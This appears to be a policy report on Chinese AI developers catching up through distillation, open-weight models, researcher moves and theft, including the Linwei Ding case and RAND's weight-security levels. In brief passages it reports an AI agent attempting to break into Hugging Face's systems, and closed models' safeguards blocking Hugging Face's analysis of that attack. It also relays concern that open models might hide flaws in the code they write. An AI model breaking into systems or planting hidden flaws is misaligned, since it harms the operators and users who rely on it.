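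Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms do the same unless it gives permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract, which is a civil matter. The company can close the customer's account, but suing a developer in another country and collecting damages is much harder.

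Intellectual property law offers less certain protection. US copyright law requires a human author, so a company would struggle to claim copyright in text its model generated. A company might argue instead that the answers reveal trade secrets, although it sells those answers to the public. No court has set a clear precedent on whether training on a competitor's output infringes intellectual property, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

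A developer that opens accounts under false identities might be committing fraud in some countries, whatever it does with the answers. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusation as an alleged violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's own statement was narrower, referring to its terms of service and its restrictions on access from certain regions.

Congress may make the law stricter. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which aims to stop foreign companies from extracting key technical features of closed American models. The committee also advanced bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

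The scholars at Fudan University accuse the Americans of a double standard. They say that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used output from OpenAI's GPT models to build Alpaca and Vicuna, and nobody called it a threat to national security. They also note that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 7 million pirated books it had allegedly downloaded for training. They see little reason to bar rivals from learning from a developer's model if the developer may learn from other people's writing without asking.

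The comparison with Alpaca is weaker than it looks. Stanford released the model only for non-commercial research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. The scholars' other example, the American coding company Cursor, is weaker still. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and did not say so at first. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to stop Chinese companies from using Claude.

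The argument about books is harder to answer. A US court found in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books without the authors' permission could be fair use. American developers rely on that principle when they train on other people's work, so it is awkward for them to reject it when a competitor trains on theirs. They can still object to false accounts and broken contracts.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

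A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert, in Interconnects, also doubts that distillation is the major factor, though he thinks it helps.

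Each side has reasons to favour its own account. If distillation explains most of the catch-up, American companies can present Chinese progress as borrowed and ask the government for protection. Chinese developers want credit for their engineering, and some of it is plainly their own. DeepSeek's compressed attention and its method for balancing experts concern how a model is built, which a rival's answers do not reveal.

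When Kimi K3 came out, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that it challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just beaten the best American models on Arena's front-end coding test, which a model that only imitated them should not be able to do. The result suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate. But Moonshot could have distilled first and then used reinforcement learning to improve K3's coding further, so the ranking gives little evidence of how much the distillation helped.

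Epoch's estimate implies that distillation contributes a lot, since reducing the compute needed several-fold would make up for much of the compute shortage. But the estimate applies only to developers who distil well and broadly, and it depends on what they would have done without a teacher. A company that could not train on Claude's answers might have paid experts to write examples, used an open-weight teacher or run more reinforcement learning. These alternatives all take more time or money, but they would provide some of the same benefit.

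A better test would be to cut off some developers' access and see how much they slow down. In 2026, American companies and the US government began doing something like this.

### What happened when access tightened

In early April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. On 23 April, Kratsios issued a White House memorandum describing foreign distillation as a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. It called for companies and the government to share information and coordinate their defences, and proposed exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry. According to a cable seen by Reuters and described by the Fudan scholars, the State Department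 then told its diplomats around the world to raise the subject with foreign governments.

The security agencies' September advisory went further, recommending that companies subtly alter their answers to requests they confidently identify as malicious distillation, without telling the user. If this works, the student model learns from slightly worse answers, and its developer may not notice for months. But a company that misidentifies a customer would be selling worse answers to someone with no reason to distrust them. Later that month, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

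At first, these measures had little visible effect on the lag. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba began the day before the White House memorandum and continued for six weeks. Kimi K3 came out in July, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and all three were close to the frontier in at least some respects. Their developers could have collected much of the material for them before the defences improved, so the models' success does not prove that distillation was unimportant.

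Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work too.

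The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, only about a month late. The person who blamed the safeguards said a US rule of 19 November, which limits Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Large models are also often late for ordinary reasons. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, for which it reused a 750-billion-parameter model it already had. By the company's account, design changes make GLM-5.4 as capable as models three or four times that size.

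When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead, Constantin reports. A follower can keep switching models in this way as long as one company with a strong model has weaker defences than the others. The defences therefore work well only if every leading developer adopts them, including those that publish their weights. Lawfare expects the United States to fail to stop distillation.

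The most direct estimate of the effect of a complete cut-off comes from inside DeepSeek. In October 2026, researchers there estimated that their lag of about three to six months could grow to nine months if they lost all access for distillation, according to The News International, which does not name its source. Ahmed also gives nine months as the possible upper limit, but the two reports appeared within a day of each other and may share a source.

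If the estimate is right, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, or roughly 3.5 to 7 ECI points at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. But the estimate starts from DeepSeek's own view of its lag. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind, so adding the same three to six months would put it 11 to 14 months behind without distillation.

The nine-month estimate also allows a rough check on the US official's claim. Chinese models were 14 months behind after GPT-4 and are now about four to six months behind, so the lag has shrunk by about nine months. If losing access to American models would lengthen the lag from five months to nine, distillation accounts for about four months of that reduction. That would make it a major reason for the catch-up, though other causes together would account for slightly more. The calculation treats one company's forecast as typical of all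 Chinese developers, so it can't settle the argument.

It also assumes that a follower would lose all the benefit at once, but a student model keeps what it has learned and can help train its successor. A cut-off would do more harm as American models improved and the collected answers became outdated, so the full effect might take a year or more to appear. In December 2026, a few weeks after the first reported delays, it is too early to tell whether the lag is growing.

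The answer matters for safety as well as commercial competition. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to work on safety. They separate the abilities Chinese developers get from domestic chips, people and data from those they get from the United States. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and is relatively easy to reduce.

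If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, a slowdown in American releases would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink more slowly than the current lag suggests. But they could still improve their models through their own reinforcement learning, and the methods for that are often public.

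## Published methods and open-weight models

Distillation requires a follower to buy answers from a rival, but a follower can also use methods and models that other developers release for free. A follower still has to build a model from a published method, but can skip most of that work by downloading an open-weight model. Both methods and models once flowed mainly from the United States to China. Leading American developers now keep many of their methods secret, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

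### What a follower saves by knowing the answer

Much of the effort of developing a new method goes into finding out what works. Suppose 20 ideas look equally promising, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. A leader who tries them in random order needs ten and a half months on average. If the leader publishes which idea works, a follower needs one month. If the leader reveals only that it is one of four ideas, the follower needs two and a half months on average.

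Even an announcement of success with no technical details helps other teams. A team whose first attempts fail can't tell whether the idea is wrong or its own code is faulty, and it may reasonably give up. Once a rival has succeeded, the team knows that more work is likely to succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

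AlphaFold 2 shows how much a follower can do with a partial description of a method. In late 2020, DeepMind's system won a competition for predicting the shapes of proteins, but the company had described it only in outline. Outsiders knew that it compared related proteins, used attention, and had a component that treats a molecule the same way however it is turned. They didn't know the detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

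RoseTTAFold, an imitation of AlphaFold 2, averaged 80 percent on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones. AlphaFold 2 averaged 90 percent, so RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computation.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way after o1. DeepSeek took a little over four months to reproduce the method, but Epoch AI has heard informally that Anthropic did it in about two weeks. If so, a company with a strong base model, plenty of chips and experienced staff can copy an advance much faster than release dates suggest. But OpenAI had likely finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was probably longer than either figure.

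### What replication still costs

A follower that knows the right method still has to make it work on its own model. Settings that suit one model can fail on another, and a technique that succeeds in a small test may stop working in a large one. Developers find out what works through experiments and failed runs, which use most of the computing power at AI companies. Copying has not replaced research at MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI notes that both spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

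The follower then has to train its own model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, the leader could gain 3.5 points in that time. Even a follower that understood the leader's new model perfectly on the day of its release would still be three months behind. Since the current lag is about four to six months, one training run could account for at least half of it.

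Published methods help a follower fastest when they apply to the second stage of training, because the follower can use them without training a new base model. This was the case with reasoning at DeepSeek.

A follower may save money as well as time. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand relay a Moonshot engineer's comment that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. They also suggest Chinese developers could buy the same training data and practice environments as American companies, but later and perhaps at a discount. Neither knows how much this matters, because the companies do not disclose what they buy.

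### Secrecy at American developers

American companies used to publish their most important methods. A 2017 Google paper described the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computation. By the time OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it was keeping its training recipe secret.

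*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains why companies guard what they know about training models. A developer that competes by training ever larger models depends on knowing how to run enormous training jobs and choose the right mixture of data. If it published that knowledge, rivals could avoid some of the same expense.

It is harder to say how much less American developers publish overall. The companies with the strongest models are the most secretive. Nvidia, which makes open-weight models as well as chips, still releases a lot of training data, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models. Developers trying to catch up can learn a great deal from both, though neither builds frontier models.

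Because OpenAI kept its methods secret, DeepSeek's R1 paper became the main public source on how to train a reasoning model, even for American universities and start-ups. The secrecy delayed other developers by months at most. Luong also credits R1 with popularising very large mixture-of-experts models among developers of open models.

Secrecy at the leading companies probably also holds back smaller American ones. Lambert and Brand say that several of these smaller companies began releasing open-weight models in 2026 and found the Chinese models hard to beat, even on their own internal tests. They think training a model people actually use takes a lot of institutional expertise, which a newcomer cannot get from published papers alone.

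### What a downloader gets

The main benefit of an open-weight model is that others can train it further. People's Daily reports that BOE, a Chinese display-panel maker, built a model for its factories by adding its own production data and manufacturing expertise to domestic open models. BOE did not have to pay for pretraining, and a company using open models this way can keep sensitive data on its own computers.

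Even a small open model can now be a good base. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would take up about 27 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it could fit on a single high-end chip. In August 2026 it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point below the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, according to Willison (2026). The Qwen model tends to reason for far too long unless the user changes its settings.

A downloaded model can also serve as a teacher for distillation, and no rival can cut off access to it.

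The files also show the model's design, including how many layers and experts it has and how its attention works. Developers often publish an explanation too. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and key training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot says its design and training improvements raised computing efficiency by 250 percent. Any developer can test these improvements, including American companies with many more chips.

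But the downloader does not get the training data, the practice environments or a record of failed attempts. It can continue training from where the developer stopped but can't repeat an earlier stage with better data. The missing data also create a security problem. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, points out that users cannot be certain that a model won't put hidden flaws into the code it writes. He quotes Lambert's view that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek models because they come from China.

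The largest models also need expensive hardware. Lambert and Brand say K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load, and they thought it could be an extra month before outsiders could retrain and use it at scale. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of equipment.

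### From Llama to Qwen

The most important early open-weight models came from Meta, which released the first Llama in February 2023. Chinese developers learned from it. 01.AI, for example, used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B but trained its own weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Only these distilled versions were built on Qwen and Llama, although Luong lists R1 itself as built on them.

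Chinese developers took the lead in open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models using downloads, user votes and other data. In Arena's user votes, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. About seven months later, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

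| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of Chinese models | 97 million (Mar 2025) | 1.15 billion (Mar 2026) |
| Total downloads of American models | 177 million (Mar 2025) | 723 million (Mar 2026) |
| Total downloads of European models | 65 million (Mar 2025) | 163 million (Mar 2026) |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10% (Nov 2023) | 70% (Feb 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (Jan 2026) |

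A derivative is a model made by training or adapting a published one. OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models, and its figures cover only the ten most used open models each month.

Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or more than four fifths. This reflects the popularity of small models more than closeness to the frontier, since about three quarters of all tracked downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Automated software tests may also download the same small model repeatedly, while a company with millions of users may download a large one only once. DeepSeek had far fewer downloads than Qwen, but its V3 and R1 models produced as much as 76 percent of the open-model text on OpenRouter in June 2025.

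Some American open models are also very popular. By May 2026, people had downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 38 million times, about six times as often as any other model in its size class.

Even so, Qwen's lead has continued to grow. Hugging Face counted 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*). People's Daily reports that OpenRouter's customers used 119 trillion tokens from Chinese models in one week in mid-November 2026. That is about 3 percent of the tokens China uses in a week, by the newspaper's own figure, so OpenRouter is a small part of the market. It also underrepresents closed American models, since most people who use Claude probably do so elsewhere.

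American companies now build on Chinese models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The investment firm Sequoia Capital judges in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products. It also says that Western developers use Chinese models as teachers for their own models, and gives the American start-up Thinking Machines as an example. Many researchers design their experiments around Alibaba's small Qwen models, so American academics now depend partly on the company's releases.

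Safety restrictions on closed models can add to this demand. Lambert and Brand describe a case from July 2026 in which an AI agent tried to break into Hugging Face's systems. The company wanted to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used Z.ai's GLM instead.

### Whether openness favours the follower

Epoch AI doubts that shared knowledge can make up for a large shortage of compute. American developers can copy Chinese ideas just as Chinese developers copy American ones, and open releases make this easier. If both sides use the same method, a company with ten times as much compute keeps that advantage. Some methods even increase the advantage, such as the transformer, which saves more computation as training runs get bigger.

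The opposing argument is that whoever is behind has more to learn. Suppose there are 12 improvements, each of which makes compute 20 percent more effective. An American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and knows ten of the improvements. The Chinese company knows six, four of which the American company also knows. The American company's total advantage, counting both compute and methods, is 10 × 1.2⁴, or about 21 times.

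If both companies publish everything, each has all 12 improvements. The Chinese company gains six and the American company gains two, so the American advantage falls from 21 times to 10 times. The remaining advantage comes entirely from compute. If only the Chinese company publishes, the American company gains two improvements and the Chinese company gains none, so the advantage rises to 10 × 1.2⁶, or about 30 times.

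The last case most resembles the current exchange of published methods between leading American and Chinese developers. American companies can read Chinese papers and inspect Chinese models, but they keep their own best work secret, so publication alone probably doesn't explain why Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier. Chinese developers must get much of what they need from their own research, distillation or people who move between companies.

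Evidence from other industries also suggests that shared knowledge has a limited effect. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase in their spending, the firm's value would rise to only about 1.6 to 2 times its original level. This is a rough comparison, because market value is not the same as a model's ability.

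Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that pretraining large models no longer gives a company any lasting advantage. DeepSeek's main techniques for saving compute were public, and much of the text that developers train on is available to anyone. But Grogan relies on a misleading figure of less than $6 million for the cost of R1. He also underrates compute, since a company with more chips can use the same public techniques on a larger scale. American companies have kept a lead on the ECI.

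Openness may matter more for competition within China. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long texts, so it did not have to invent its own. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open models in about six months. China has seven or eight serious developers sharing a limited supply of chips. If they all kept their methods secret, each would have to use some of its chips to repeat the others' experiments.

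### Closed releases in 2026

In early 2026, several Chinese developers moved towards closed models. Alibaba had kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025. Hwang reports that in the spring of 2026, Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own services, although it had released the weights of the previous Omni model. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was also closed.

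The companies needed money, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that keeps its best model closed is the only seller, so it avoids competing with every cloud company that could run the model if it were open.

This turn was only partial. In July, Moonshot released K3's weights, and in August Alibaba said it would release those of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, while Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

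A shortage of chips can make an open release more attractive. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked enough computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could run the model on their own chips. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that Moonshot still tries to earn money from this by requiring commercial licences for large-scale use. MiniMax has also tightened its licences, while Tencent has relaxed the terms for its Hunyuan model.

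The Chinese government could make this decision for all of them. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers abroad, and they undercut American prices. Webster thinks officials are unlikely to ban them for fear of dissidents, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but that a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds.

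The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials have discussed limiting foreign access in meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits could cover both open and closed models, but they might apply only to future models and might never take effect, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

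If more of the best Chinese models become closed, smaller Chinese developers and American start-ups would lose the most, because they would have to start from weaker models or pay for access. The leading American companies would lose much less, especially if Chinese developers kept publishing their methods.

The effect on China's own lag is less clear, because a developer can still build on its own weights after it stops sharing them. In the short term, income from a closed model could help it buy more compute and catch up faster. Over several years, Chinese developers might progress more slowly if each had to rediscover what the others already knew. If developers stopped releasing weights, open-weight models would become a worse guide to China's abilities, since the best Chinese model might be months ahead of anything outsiders could download.

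## Researchers who move and secrets that are stolen

American developers publish only part of what they know about training frontier models. A Chinese company can obtain some of the rest by hiring a researcher who did the work, which is usually legal, or by stealing files. Either way, the benefit depends on what the company can do with the knowledge.

### What a researcher takes to a new job

Papers mostly report what worked, but a researcher also remembers what failed, which can save a new employer a lot of time. In the earlier example of 20 equally promising ideas, a developer that tests one a month needs ten and a half months on average to find the one that works. If it hires someone who has already watched 12 of them fail, it has only eight left to try and needs four and a half months on average.

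Researchers also learn how to run large training jobs, including how to tell early that a run on thousands of chips is going wrong. With experience, they get better at judging which experiments to try next. That judgment matters most to developers with few chips, because they can't run as many experiments.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. The central idea of the transformer could leak in a casual conversation, but a complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. A company that hires one person therefore gets ideas and judgement quickly, but still has to rebuild the engineering.

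The RAND report also gives a rough way to value this knowledge. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a developer whose methods are five months out of date needs about one and a half times as much compute (2^(5/8)) for the same result. Hiring people who know all the newer methods would remove that disadvantage, but would do little to help the developer catch a rival with ten times the compute. But the rate is an average, and a single large advance such as reasoning can be worth much more.

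### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) is the most detailed study of a Chinese developer's staff. It traces the careers of the people credited on five DeepSeek papers, including the V3 and R1 papers. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, extended it in June 2026 to cover V3.2 and V4.

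| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |

More than half of the authors had studied and worked only in China. In the first study, 49 of the 201 authors had a US affiliation, but 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States, which leaves about 9 percent with a longer American connection. The 49 had ties to 65 American institutions, many of them universities, and no more than three had ties to the same one. DeepSeek evidently did not build R1 by hiring a large group from OpenAI or Google.

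Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a publication database that can confuse researchers who share a name, so some of the foreign careers may belong to other people. Their results place some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. They also show Wenfeng Liang, which is the name of DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Errors like these would add foreign jobs to careers spent entirely in China, so the true share of home-trained authors could be higher than 55 percent. But the database would also miss anyone who worked at an American company without publishing.

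Foreign experience seems to be more common among DeepSeek's most important researchers. In the 2026 update, only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. The authors with US affiliations were also the most cited group.

Chinese developers' home-grown staff can do original work, not only copy others. Chan told the House committee that their papers contain genuine innovations that American researchers recognise.

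### Which way researchers move

In the Hoover update, 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there. The study can't show how much talent the United States is losing overall, because it covers only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and leaves out almost everyone who came from China and went to work for Google or OpenAI. To measure how often Chinese researchers leave, a study has to start with those already in the United States.

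*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, tracked 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. They came from a sample that MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, had drawn from researchers with papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. The share who stayed has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

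Those 87 stayed despite good reasons to leave. From 2018, the US government restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

Money is one reason for AI researchers to stay in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

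The United States is having more trouble attracting new researchers than keeping the ones it has. At NeurIPS 2019, American institutions employed or taught 59 percent of the sampled authors and Chinese institutions 11 percent. By 2022 the American share had fallen to 42 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 percent. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from China made up 29 percent of authors in 2019 and nearly half in 2022.

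The 2022 study did not report how many of these Chinese-educated researchers worked in China, but its other figures allow an estimate. If everyone at a Chinese institution had also taken a first degree in China, 11 of every 29 Chinese-educated authors, or 38 percent, would have worked in China in 2019. The actual figure was 37 percent, so the assumption is nearly right. The same calculation for 2022 gives 28 out of nearly 50, or at least 56 percent. By this estimate, the share of its best researchers that China kept or won back rose from little more than a third to more than half in three years.

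More researchers probably still move from China to the United States than the other way, since few who settle in America go back, but the gap is shrinking. Zegart and Johnston warned in September 2026 that America's advantages over China in developing, attracting and keeping scientific talent were narrowing rapidly.

Knowledge of how to build frontier models probably flows from the United States to China. An engineer who leaves an American AI company for Beijing may know a great deal about its methods, while a student who leaves a Chinese university for California brings ability but few industrial secrets. Epoch AI points out that researchers also move from developers with little compute to those with a lot. But a researcher who left DeepSeek for an American company would bring less new knowledge, because DeepSeek publishes so much.

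A few returnees can also have a disproportionate effect. One of the ten in Carnegie's sample was Yang Zhilin, who returned to China after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, whose Kimi models have since come closer to the American frontier than almost any other Chinese models. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

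This is why some people object to broad restrictions on Chinese students and researchers. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that the American AI industry has gained a great deal from these students and researchers. A ban might have kept Yang from studying in Pittsburgh, but it would also have kept out most of the 87 who stayed.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

A company can also try to steal knowledge without hiring the people who have it, and how much it gains depends on what it steals.

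| Stolen material | What the thief gains | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | A way to improve many later models | Chips, data and engineers to apply them |
| Chip and data-centre designs | A shortcut to better hardware and the software that runs it | Factories that can make the chips |
| Model weights | One finished model, ready to run and train further | The ability to build its successor, and chips to serve many users |

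Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made every later model much more useful, though the theft would not have given them a working model. The advantage would have lasted until other developers found the method themselves, which takes weeks for some methods and years for others.

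Stolen chip designs take longer to become useful because the thief has to find a factory that can make the chip, adapt the design to that factory, and write or adapt the software. China's lack of advanced chip factories makes this especially difficult.

If a Chinese developer stole an American model's weights on the day the model came out, it could use them immediately, and its lag at that level of ability would drop to almost zero. If the American company released a better model six months later, the Chinese developer would again be behind, by six months, unless it had also stolen the new weights or improved the old ones in the meantime.

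The thief could improve the stolen model with more reinforcement learning, much as Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 without a new pretrained base. It could also distil the model into one of its own, using the full probabilities that American companies do not sell. It could learn some of the methods behind the model from the file. But, like someone who downloads open weights, it would lack the training data and experience needed to build a new base of the same quality.

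Compute would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. A government could run the model for hacking or intelligence work on a modest number of chips. Offering it to millions of customers would take far more chips and make the theft much easier to discover.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets for use in China was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not mention the weights or training recipe of any Google model.

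While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, which Business Today (2026) names as Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

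In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious charge, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government",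 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions add little to the evidence that the Chinese state was involved, because a government can impose them without proving its case to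 a jury.

The case proves that one employee could take many valuable files from one of the world's most capable technology companies. It is much weaker evidence that theft has helped China catch up, because the Justice Department describes Ding's plans for a supercomputer, but not a working machine or any model that a Chinese developer trained with Google's secrets.

Prosecutors have also struggled to prove state involvement outside AI. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* by the law firm Sidley. The firm notes that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result in such cases. But prosecutors did convict Walter Liew, a businessman charged in the same affair, who was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

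### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels for developers to protect against theft, each matched to a class of attacker. The table gives the rough size of a single operation that each level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
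| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 | One year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

The figures for level 3 describe criminal groups. A disloyal employee has far less money and expertise but already has access, as in Ding's theft. RAND says only that a level 5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

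Level 4 is the most relevant to competition between the United States and China. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year. Each operation would cost up to $10 million, or about a tenth of the $100 million that people often quote for training GPT-4, so a government that expected to succeed would find theft much cheaper than training a model.

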